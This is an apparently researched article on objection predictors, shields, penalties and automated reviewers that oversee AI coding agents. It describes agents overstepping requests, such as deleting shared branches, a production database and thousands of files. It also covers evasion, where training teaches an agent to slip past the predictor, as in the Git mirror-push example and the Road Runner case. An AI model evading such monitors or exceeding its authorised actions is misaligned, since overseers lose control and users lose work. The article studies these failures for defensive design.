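# Training AI agents on predicted overseer objections

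## What it means to act on an objection before it is made

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or filling in web forms. It normally has an *overseer*, a person or group with the authority to stop it, refuse an action or correct what it did. An *objection* is any observable act of the overseer against an action, such as a veto, a takeover, an emergency stop, a rejected request or a written complaint. Overseers are slow, expensive and often inattentive, so researchers and software companies build *objection predictors*, models that estimate, before an action takes effect, whether the overseer would object to it. Developers can use a predictor's output to stop the agent or to train it. The open question is whether training makes the agent act in ways the overseer would approve of, or only teaches it to avoid triggering the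 predictor.

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, which most programmers use to keep a project's history, a branch is a separate line of work. Some branches exist only on the user's machine, while others are on a shared server, where colleagues may still need them. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks out those whose names fit a pattern, and is about to delete them. The case comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which the AI company Anthropic describes incidents with its own coding agent. Anthropic says the request does not cover the deletion, because the wording is vague, the deletion would permanently destroy work, and the user may have meant only the local branches. The agent understands the general goal and has no hostile purpose, but it goes further than the user asked.

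Given the request and the proposed command, an objection predictor might estimate a 0.9 probability of an objection. A developer can use that estimate to block the command with a *shield*, a component between the agent and its environment. The shield prevents the deletion or substitutes something harmless, such as printing the list of branches. This saves the branches but doesn't change the agent, so it will propose the same command if it gets the same request tomorrow.

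A developer can also use the predicted chance of an objection as a *penalty*, a negative reward in training. In an invented example, an automatic grader gives 1 point for clearing every old branch, including the remote ones, and 0.6 for clearing only the local ones. The penalty is twice the predicted chance of an objection. Clearing every branch, with a predicted chance of 0.9, scores 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Clearing only the local ones, with a predicted chance of 0.05, scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Over many practice runs the agent shifts towards the local clean-up, and it may keep doing this even without a shield.

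A *critic*, a model that states in words what is wrong with a draft, plan or action, can instead point out that several of these branches are on the shared server and that the user never mentioned the server. The agent then revises its plan, deletes the local branches and asks about the rest. Cursor, which makes a code editor, already has its reviewing model send the agent an explanation, and the agent can then often narrow the action or choose another tool. A stop without an explanation gives the agent much less information. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) points out that such a stop marks a behaviour as one that should not continue but leaves open what the agent should do instead.

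### Learning by trial

The penalty is part of *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent improves by trying things and receiving scores. The *state* is the situation in which the agent must choose, which here includes the user's request, the list of branches and the output of earlier commands. The *action* is what the agent does next, such as running a delete command. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, given what it observes. For a language model, the policy amounts to a set of probabilities over the commands it might write. The *reward* is a number that arrives after an action or at the end of the task. A training program runs the agent through many tasks and adjusts the policy so that choices that led to high reward become more likely and others less likely, without anyone having to write down the right command.

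When an agent learns by trial and error, somebody has to bear the consequences of its errors. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) observed in *Trial without Error* that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its environment will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. They call an action catastrophic only if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even on the first day of training. A self-driving car may be allowed to drive too slowly while it learns, for example, but not to hit pedestrians.

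The argument is weaker for present-day coding agents, since a language model has learned a good deal about Git, including warnings against deleting shared work, before reinforcement learning begins. But the agent can't work out from that general knowledge what this user meant by "old branches", and the incident happened anyway. Developers can also let an agent practise on a disposable copy of a project, where a deletion hurts no one. But the copy must reproduce whatever makes the deletion wrong, including the colleague who would have missed the branch, and Saunders and colleagues thought that simulating people accurately was infeasible for many tasks. The alternative is to use an objection predictor. If a shield stops the command and the agent still receives the penalty, as in their 2017 experiments with video games, the agent can learn from the attempt without anyone being harmed.

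### Why not simply ask the overseer

A person who read every command could do all this without a predictor, but it would take too much time. Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching a game-playing agent through 100 million frames would take someone at least a year. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined tool calls from ordinary use, the single steps in which an agent runs a command or queries a service. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of the calls in the simplest tasks and 67% in the most complex. One likely reason for the drop is that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, though complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

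Only 0.8% of the actions in that sample of nearly a million calls appeared irreversible, according to an estimate by Anthropic's own model. If the estimate is roughly right, an overseer who must approve every action reads about 124 reversible ones for each irreversible one. The overseer's attention would probably lapse under those conditions.

When an agent acts very fast, an objection is worth most before the command starts. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car-rental businesses, in nine seconds, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's record of AI incidents. In September a developer reported in a since-deleted Reddit post, covered in TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, that an agent had removed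 48,218 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent was rebuilding a test environment and mistook Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere, for ordinary folders. It followed them into the live project and damaged the Git history beyond recovery. The agent removed about 470 files a second, so an overseer watching the screen could have objected within seconds and still lost thousands of files.

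Whether an action can be undone depends partly on how the system is designed, as the PocketOS case also shows. The cloud host, Railway, later recovered the data. Its dashboard had always delayed deletions for 48 hours, but deletions through its programming interface were immediate and had no undo option. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway then extended the delay to the programming interface. With such a delay, the overseer can object afterwards and lose little, so there is less need to predict the objection. The case for prediction is strongest when nobody can add an undo option, such as when an agent emails a customer, publishes a password, or deletes a branch whose only copy is on the server.

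### Objection, disapproval and prediction

"What the overseer would object to" can mean at least two things. The first is the objection the overseer would actually make, given the information on their screen and the attention they happen to have. The second is their *disapproval*, the judgement they would reach after looking carefully with the relevant facts, whether or not they ever object. The number the predictor returns is distinct from both. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical definition of what such a model should estimate: the probability that the human intervenes at this step, given what is on the page, the action the agent proposes and everything that came before. This definition covers only objections and doesn't consider whether the human was right to intervene.

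A tired reviewer can fail to object to something they would disapprove of. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and changed one permission prompt in each session to show a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, and the testers were working in a purpose-built environment with none of their own code at risk, so 13.6% may well understate the care people take over their own projects. Those caveats less easily explain the decline within sessions. Anthropic also found that its real users approve 97% of permission prompts. Someone at their sixtieth prompt of the afternoon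 could easily approve a deletion of remote branches that they would strongly object to the next morning.

Guo and colleagues recorded 20 people working with a web agent on 400 tasks and found that users may stop the agent to prevent a mistake it has not yet made, especially if the mistake would be irreversible or they have already had to repeat the task. For example, a user who lost work last week might stop a coding agent while it is still listing branches, a command that changes nothing. Other interruptions are not about a particular harm. In Anthropic's autonomy data, 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive, and another 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. A user's silence is also hard to interpret. One group in the web study never intervened, and Guo and colleagues left that group out of training because it gave the model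 no interventions to predict.

The predictor can also fail where the overseer would not. In the game *Road Runner*, Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier to imitate a human who blocked any action about to get the character killed. After 16 million frames, the agent was dying nearly as often as with no oversight. It had learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer, because being killed there made it repeat an easy level and earn extra points. The agent died in the usual way, but its position presumably looked unlike anything in the classifier's training examples. A similar failure could happen in Git. A "mirror" push makes the server match the user's machine, so it removes every branch from the server that no longer exists locally. An agent that deletes its local copies and then pushes this way has deleted the remote branches without issuing a command to delete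 them. A predictor that learned from explicit delete commands might well put the chance of an objection at 0.05.

A developer can find failures like the one in *Road Runner* by comparing predictions with a fresh set of recorded objections, provided the set contains such cases. This comparison can't reveal the tired reviewer's errors, because the records contain the same errors. A model that perfectly reproduced the decisions of Anthropic's testers would get a perfect score and let through about 86% of the dangerous commands.

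Even an attentive overseer can fail to object if they see only part of what the agent did. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, contrast an ideal evaluator, who assesses the complete record of an agent's actions, with a human who has the time and capacity to see only part of it. For example, a user who reads the summary "14 old branches removed" at the end of a session may be paying attention but find no reason in it to object.

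### Tracking and evasion

Suppose developers train the agent with the penalty for some weeks, and the number of predicted objections drops. This could happen in two ways, which would look the same on a chart of predicted objections. In *tracking*, predicted objections fall because the agent does fewer things the overseer disapproves of. For example, it clears the local branches and asks before touching the server. In *evasion*, they fall because the agent keeps doing what the overseer disapproves of, but in a form the predictor misses. For example, it switches from the delete command to the mirror push.

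Evasion requires no intention to deceive. In the invented scoring above, deleting the remote branches scored −0.8 and the local clean-up scored 0.5. The mirror push clears everything, so the grader gives it 1 point, and its predicted chance of an objection is 0.05, so it loses only 0.1 and ends with 0.9, the highest score of the three. If the agent tries it once by chance, ordinary reinforcement learning will make the agent more likely to repeat it.

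The same numbers illustrate a general result that Li and colleagues take from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical study of training on feedback from people who see only part of what happened. A policy's true score is what an ideal evaluator would give it, its observed score is what it receives in training, and its error is the observed score minus the true one. A worse policy can win in training only if its error exceeds the better policy's error by at least the gap between their true scores, because its observed score must be at least as high as the better policy's. If the overseer would certainly disapprove of the mirror push, its true score is 1 − 2 = −1, so its error is 1.9. The local clean-up has a true score of 0.5 and, if the predictor is right about it, an error of zero. The push's true score is lower by 1.5 but its error is larger by 1.9,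 so it wins. Had the predictor given the push a probability of 0.3, it would have scored 0.4 and lost. An imperfect predictor can therefore still keep evasion from being rewarded over honest work, but its mistakes have to be small compared with what the agent can gain from them.

Tracking an overseer's objections does not guarantee useful work. Pronovost and colleagues describe a simulated spacecraft whose overseer intervenes when it descends too fast near the ground. The spacecraft can avoid interventions by landing well or by staying away from the ground. Similarly, a coding agent that deletes nothing whenever it is asked to clean up branches would draw no objection to a deletion, but it would leave the user's repository as cluttered as before.

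The first steps are to collect objections worth learning from, build a predictor, and decide how sure it must be before it blocks an action. Its output can be used to block or replace actions or to penalise them in training, or a critic's written objections can replace it. The next steps are to examine the evidence on when such training changes the agent's conduct and when it teaches evasion, and to test whether the predictions still match what the overseer would disapprove of.

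## Collecting objections worth learning from

A predictor can learn only from what somebody recorded while an overseer watched an agent. The record needs at least the state, the proposed action, and whether the overseer stopped it. Saunders and colleagues stored these for every frame their human watched, along with the substitute action and the penalty for each blocked action. In *MILE*, a study of people correcting robot arms, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) also recorded the next state and kept the steps on which the human did nothing. Guo and colleagues logged who took each step, with a timestamp and a snapshot of the web page.

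For the branch clean-up, a fuller record might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| State | The request "clean up old branches", the list of branches, the output of earlier commands |
| What the overseer saw | One line containing the delete command |
| Proposed action | Delete 14 branches from the server |
| Response | Refused |
| Replacement | Delete the local branches only |
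| Timing | 41st prompt of the session, refused after six seconds |
| Reason | "Colleagues still use two of these" |

What the overseer saw needs its own entry because it can be much less than what the agent saw. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, points out that approval prompts show commands but not their effects on the user's files. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the script. If the training data include the script's contents but the overseer saw only its name, the predictor will learn that people accept such contents.

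The time of an objection doesn't show which action provoked it. Guo and colleagues found that some users step in late and finish the task themselves, while others step in early, make a short correction and hand control back. A user who takes over at step 12 may be objecting to that step or may just want to do the rest, so it helps to record whether the agent got control back.

### What a missing objection means

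Most entries in such a log will be approvals. Anthropic reports a 97% approval rate, and *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that users of Amazon's coding agent approved 97.1% of requests in a one-week sample. These rates alone don't show that people are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. Testing whether people would refuse harmful requests requires showing them some.

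In Anthropic's August 2026 study, 143 of the 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command planted in one prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. The research vendor that ran the sessions changed only the text of the prompt, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. Anthropic's automated classifier, which looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had let through. By subtraction, both the testers and the classifier let 110 commands through.

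The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over a long session, while the classifier's stayed flat. The classifier's 89% covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But only the human figure matters for collecting labels, and it is very low.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and another model did the grading, but it suggests that the testers' inattention was not just a result of an artificial task.

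Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more closely, which seems plausible because a plan describes in words what the agent intends to do. A plan also gives users more to disagree with, and many rejections may be requests for a different approach rather than objections to harm. Plan rejections are therefore a richer source of objections, but a predictor trained on them would also learn a good deal about users' tastes.

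Suppose a developer trains a predictor on the permission clicks. Predicting approval every time would match 97% of them. A well-fitted model might do better, estimating the chance of an objection at about 0.14 for a plainly dangerous command and 0.03 for an ordinary one. (The two figures come from different groups of people, so this is only a rough comparison.) If the developer blocked only actions with a predicted chance of objection above one half, neither command would be blocked. The developer could set the threshold between the two figures instead, but for prompts late in a session the higher one falls to about 0.05, which leaves hardly any gap. Collecting more clicks of the same kind would only make these estimates more precise.

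An approval is stronger evidence that an action was acceptable when the overseer was more likely to catch a problem. Suppose 1% of actions are objectionable and the overseer never refuses an acceptable one. An approval then lowers the chance that the action was objectionable from 1% to 0.1% if the overseer catches 90% of bad actions, but only to 0.87% if the overseer catches 13.6%. A developer can estimate the catch rate by planting known bad commands, as Anthropic's vendor did, and then give less weight to approvals from tired reviewers.

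Some actions drew no objection because nobody had the chance to make one. A quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's coding agent start with permission prompts bypassed, and 62% of users have at least once bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. At Amazon, Giri and Raina found that 13.4% of sessions started with all approvals off. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had let actions run without review, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Recording these actions as approved is inaccurate, so the log needs a separate "not asked" value.

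Choosing more careful overseers may not help much. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The data are self-reported, and the sample was not meant to be representative. Similarly, one practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another says they sometimes go straight to bypassing them.

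Better approval prompts are a more promising fix. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves the user essentially guessing, and that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. A prompt like "Remove 14 branches from the shared server; three have no other copy" would give the overseer something specific to object to.

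### Why people step in

A developer who knew how people decide to intervene could infer what they think of an agent's behaviour when they don't step in. Korkmaz and Bıyık treat choosing not to intervene as feedback, because it suggests that the robot was doing well enough. They model the decision as depending on what the person expects the robot to do and how much effort it takes to intervene. Someone who sees a robot arm moving fast towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter will probably grab the controls, but they are less likely to bother if the jar is plastic.

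For a given action that the human would take, the model is

P(intervene) = Φ(*Q*<sub>human</sub> − *Q*<sub>expected</sub> − *c*)

Here *Q*<sub>human</sub> is how well things should go if the human takes that action, *Q*<sub>expected</sub> is how well they should go on average given what the human believes the robot will do, and *c* is the cost of stepping in. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution function, turns the result into a probability. The full model averages this probability over the actions the human might choose.

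To illustrate with invented numbers for the branch clean-up, suppose the local clean-up is worth 1, deleting the remote branches is worth −2, and the trouble of interrupting counts as 1. A user who expects the agent to stay local intervenes with probability Φ(1 − 1 − 1) = Φ(−1), about 0.16. A user who expects it to delete the remote branches intervenes with probability Φ(1 + 2 − 1) = Φ(2), about 0.98. If the trouble of interrupting rises to 3, the second user's probability drops to 0.5, although their opinion of the deletion hasn't changed.

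The formula doesn't include the agent's next action. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the human decides before seeing what the robot will do next, since a robot can't check every movement with a person first. A permission prompt does show the action, but a user who clicks without reading is in much the same position as the robot's supervisor. On this model, a good track record makes people less likely to object to a bad action. If an agent has behaved well all afternoon, the user expects a local clean-up, and the odds of intervening are 0.16 even when the next command is a mirror push.

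Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with 10 people who supervised a robot arm fitting a block through a matching hole. Participants intervened in about 30–40% of cases. The model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds and better than always guessing "no intervention". Its designers acknowledge two weaknesses: it assumes that people have an accurate picture of the robot, and it uses only the current state, whereas real people may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

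*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied how long supervisors wait before taking over from a robot. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, giving 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. For each task, the researchers separately trained a strong reference policy to estimate the value of any state or action. Relative to the best available action, the robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. But people took over when the robot had stopped making progress or begun to lose ground, measured by comparing the value of the current state with that of the state some steps earlier.

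Their model of the decision therefore has one probability of intervening when recent progress is below a threshold and another when it is above. On held-out data from the same kind of sessions it did better than the alternatives, though not well in absolute terms:

| Model of when people intervene | Share of predicted interventions that were real | Share of real interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
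| Random, at the observed rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

More than four in five of the best model's alarms were false. The study's protocol had participants take over when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may have partly produced the result. None of the tasks involved a disaster, so the takeovers were closer to help than to vetoes. An overseer watching for a destructive command might well react to that single command. The finding still means that a log has to keep the history, because isolated states and actions can't explain a takeover that came from ten steps of drifting.

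The same data give reason for caution about the "replacement" field. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated the ratio of the time the task would take after a person's action to the time it would take after the best possible action. The ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 when people demonstrated the task from the start. In 30% of the takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal. People who take over in a hurry often know that something is wrong but not what the best alternative is, so their next actions are better evidence that they objected than of what the agent should have done.

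### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the time that a human must spend watching:

cost = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In an experiment with the video game *Pong*, it counted as a catastrophe if the agent's paddle entered a zone near the bottom of the screen. The human took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the predictor needed 120 catastrophic examples. Collecting those examples therefore required 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds of the human's time, or about 4.4 hours.

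Catastrophes were this common because a beginner agent kept steering into the zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and the number of observations per catastrophe rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already behaved this well, labeling enough data to teach the same simple rule would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break (333 eight-hour days). Even at a tenth of a second per label, which Saunders and colleagues treat as the limit of human speed, it would take two weeks around the clock.

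Training a predictor takes more human review when the agent is safer, because a safer agent provides fewer examples of what to object to. An agent that learns faster also provides fewer examples. Developers of coding agents need a lot of review from the start, because they begin with a model that rarely does anything terrible. If one action in 10,000 is objectionable, reading an action takes five seconds, and the predictor needs 1,000 examples, the reviewing takes about 13,900 hours, or seven years of full-time work.

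The formula also leaves out the overseer's mistakes. If the overseer notices only 13.6% of the bad actions, it takes about seven times as long to collect the same number of objections, and the missed actions enter the log as approvals. Two of the researchers oversaw the agents in the 2017 experiments and still mislabelled some frames. In *Road Runner*, the agent's death rate fell by a factor of 20 after someone spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and the predictor was retrained.

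### Asking about behaviour nobody has carried out

Collecting objections takes less work if a larger share of the actions the overseer sees are bad. Saunders and colleagues suggest using an agent that seeks out catastrophes early on, which is acceptable in a video game but not on a company's server. A safer method may be to have overseers judge dangerous commands that never run, as testers did with the prompt that Anthropic's vendor planted.

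*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a systematic procedure called ReQueST. A model first learns from recorded runs how the environment responds to actions. A program uses that model to compose short sequences of behaviour, and the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several classifiers learn from the labels, the program composes new sequences, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied with what the classifiers have learned. The agent starts to act only after this process ends.

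The program looks for four kinds of sequence: those the classifiers disagree on most, rate highest, or rate lowest, and those least like anything the user has already labelled. The lowest-rated sequences supply unsafe examples that a well-behaved agent would hardly ever produce. The highest-rated ones expose behaviour that the classifiers wrongly rate highly. In the branch example, a search for the plan with the best predicted score would find the mirror push, and the user could object before any agent had tried it, but only if they understood what a mirror push does.

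The sequences also have to be believable. ReQueST searches for the sequence that maximises usefulness plus a constant times the log of the sequence's probability under the learned model of the environment. When the constant is zero, the program can propose situations that could never occur or that the user can't understand. When it is very large, the program sticks to ordinary behaviour and may miss the interesting cases. The best setting depended on the task, since a zero constant was critical in a simple navigation task but strict realism did best in a car-racing game.

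In the navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting one during training, and its agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods, which could get feedback only on states they had reached in the training environment, did not learn about any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed the task to produce this contrast by starting training far from the trap and testing close to it. They also used simulated users who knew exactly which states were unsafe.

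Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) later worked with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent had to collect apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors first spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, which supplied the data for a learned simulator. A contractor then spent 10 person-hours watching simulated clips and drawing a curve for each one with the mouse to show how good or bad each moment was. A standard reinforcement learning agent fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. The ReQueST agent's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them contractors' own slips during the exploration. However, the ReQueST agent ate only two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three.

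Judging behaviour took 6% of the human hours and building the simulator took the rest, but a developer can reuse a simulator for later tasks. For a coding agent, the simulator can be a disposable copy of the project, and writing a hypothetical command takes almost no effort. The harder limit, which Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method assumes humans can recognise an unsafe state when they see it. They also describe the work as extremely monotonous and recommend frequent breaks and short stints. Given the decline that Anthropic measured over fifty prompts, this advice seems to be as much about the quality of the labels as about the contractors' welfare.

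### Letting the agent ask

Another approach is to leave the agent alone until it asks for help. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, built a system called PAINT for robots that can get stuck, for instance by knocking an object off the table. A classifier estimates whether the agent can still recover on its own. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent calls a human, who resets the scene and labels the steps since the last call.

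The human doesn't have to label every step. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the human can find the first irreversible state by checking the midpoint of the run, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating. For a run of 1,000 steps, this takes about ten checks. PAINT needed 3,260 labels for 200,000 states in a maze task, and around 100 interventions in 3 million steps on simulated object-handling tasks.

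The halving trick works only if the damage is permanent, so it would suit a question such as "could we still recover the shared branches at this point?" An overseer may object to step 5 but not to step 6, so for ordinary objections each step still needs its own label. In PAINT, the human also steps in after the damage, which is acceptable when the remedy is to put a mug back on a table. To protect the branches, the agent has to ask before it runs the command. Saunders and colleagues describe a version that blocks any unfamiliar action and sends it to a human to judge later. The delay could improve the label, since the overseer can review the case with the facts at hand, when they aren't busy with other work.

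Amazon's product already asks selectively. Giri and Raina report that an automated review sends about 2% of the actions it examines to the user and blocks under 1%. Fewer prompts should leave people with more attention for each. But this method collects objections only when the automated reviewer was unsure. If it confidently approves the mirror push by mistake, no human will see the push, and the log will never contain the correction. Xie and colleagues report a related problem in PAINT, whose classifier can become unreliable when irreversible states turn up only late in training. Sending the overseer a small random sample of the confidently approved actions would cover part of this gap, though it would add some boring prompts.

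### Attaching the reason

A user who refuses the delete command may object to deleting anything, to touching the server, or to losing two branches in particular, and the refusal alone doesn't show which. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* judged the same permission acceptable or unacceptable depending on its scope, the task and the environment. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues step in when an agent misunderstands the task, picks an unsuitable approach or changes more than they requested. A predictor trained on the bare refusal may learn only to flag the word "delete", but the reason "colleagues still use two of these" gives it some basis for flagging the mirror push as well.

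Saunders and colleagues proposed adding explanations to the labels. They expected each label to take longer but the predictor to learn from fewer examples, though they did not test this. By their formula, the extra time should be small because only the objections need a reason. If each reason takes ten seconds to write, the 120 catastrophes in *Pong* add 20 minutes to 4.4 hours of watching, so explanations would save time overall if they reduced the number of examples needed by a tenth.

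Reasons also help distinguish objections to harm from other objections. Guo and colleagues found that users stepped in to correct errors, to take over when the agent struggled with a complicated page, and to enforce preferences they had never stated. For example, someone who asked for toothpaste might not mention a brand until they saw the agent choosing the wrong one. A predictor trained only on the interruption could learn to expect objections to buying toothpaste. If the log includes the reason, the predictor can learn to expect objections when the user hasn't named a brand.

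## Building the predictor and setting its threshold

A developer with a log of objections can train a model to imitate them. The developer can instead give a general-purpose language model a written policy, the user's request and the proposed action, and have it judge whether the policy forbids the action and whether the user authorised it. The developer then uses the log mainly to test the model and improve the policy's wording. Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on a written policy for their coding agents.

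### Imitating past objections

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to build a safety classifier. People label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier learns what the unsafe ones have in common without being given the policy. Such a classifier is fast and cheap to run. The models OpenAI was announcing read a policy directly, but OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform them. However, collecting the labels takes time and money, and changing the policy means retraining the classifier.

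Objections are rarely so plentiful. Guo and colleagues trained on 1,247 steps of web browsing, and users had intervened in about one in eight. On 251 further steps, their best model was right 85.3% of the time, the same as if it had always predicted no intervention. It did somewhat better on the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted interventions that were real with the share of real interventions predicted. It scored 0.302, compared with 0.257 for always predicting an intervention and zero for never predicting one. Sixteen people still rated a web agent with such a predictor 36.8% more highly than earlier users had rated the same agent without it. The predictor only decided when to ask the user, so a wrong guess did little harm, but a predictor this weak would be a poor basis for blocking actions.

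Imitation works better when people answer similar questions repeatedly. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share, such as a passport number with a travel-booking tool. Their model combines a user's past answers with those of people who answered similarly. It matched 85.1% of the decisions held back for testing, while always granting permission would have matched 69%. The model would also have granted 15.2% of the requests that users refused. Without the user's past answers, its accuracy fell to 66.9%, slightly worse than always granting permission. It did badly on people whose answers varied by subject. It was right only 49% of the time for one user who shared travel and health data freely but tended to refuse in finance and shopping.

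Developers can use hindsight instead of relying on people's clicks. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) trains a model that monitors a coding agent and either allows an action, sends it back with advice or pauses to ask a human. The model aims to intervene when doing so should improve the agent's chance of completing the task. This kind of model predicts failure rather than objections. Deleting the remote branches, for example, would complete the clean-up, but an overseer could still object to it.

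### Applying a written policy

A written policy can work without a log, and a developer can change it by editing a sentence. It can also cover actions that nobody has tried. A rule against irreversibly deleting other people's work applies to the mirror push, provided the model works out what the push does. The main drawback is the computation needed to reason about each case. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of the total computing power in some of its launches. To reduce the load, it uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model examines.

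Ordinary users may not be the right people to write the policy. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved every action by hand, and 14.5 points less than people whose agent had an automated reviewer.

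The rules mostly failed because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the decisions came back to them during the day, and they often said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, 133 ran after a participant approved them and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A company can avoid this by writing firm default rules itself and letting users add to them, but it must then also specify what counts as the user's permission.

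### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the company's automated reviewer, which launched as a preview on March 24 and became available to all users in July. Anthropic designed it so that most actions skip the language model. Tools that only read, such as file searches, run immediately, and so do actions that match a narrow rule the user set, such as one allowing a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broader rules, such as one that allows any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands through unexamined. Edits to files inside the project also skip review, since the user can check them later in Git.

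Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The command to delete branches from the server would go there too. At launch the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose language model, working from a long prompt. The prompt contains more than twenty rules about what to block, a few exceptions, and a description of the servers and services to trust. The rules cover irreversible destruction, weakened security, untrusted code or destinations, and actions that bypass review or affect other people. The model checks the action against the rules, then the exceptions, then what the user authorised. Under the prompt, the model should judge a command by its real effect rather than its wording, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model should judge what the script does.

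The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is told to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags the action, the model gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Because only the final instruction changes, the system can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent's arguments, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved a deletion, don't influence the decision. It withholds the results because they can contain text planted by an attacker, and a separate check scans them before the agent reads them. For the branch clean-up, the classifier would receive the user's request and the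 delete command, but not the agent's claim that the branches were abandoned or the list of branches that might support it. Anthropic accepts this loss of information, although it also leaves the classifier unable to determine whether the agent looked up a job's identifier or invented it.

When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the command results, it caught fewer overeager actions, possibly because a longer record is harder to read and includes more of the agent's framing. The classifier missed the fewest overeager actions when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

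When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decision back to the user.

### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured the classifier's *false-positive rate*, which is the share of acceptable actions it blocks, and its *false-negative rate*, which is the share of dangerous actions it allows.

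| | False positives, real traffic | False negatives, real overeager actions | False negatives, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
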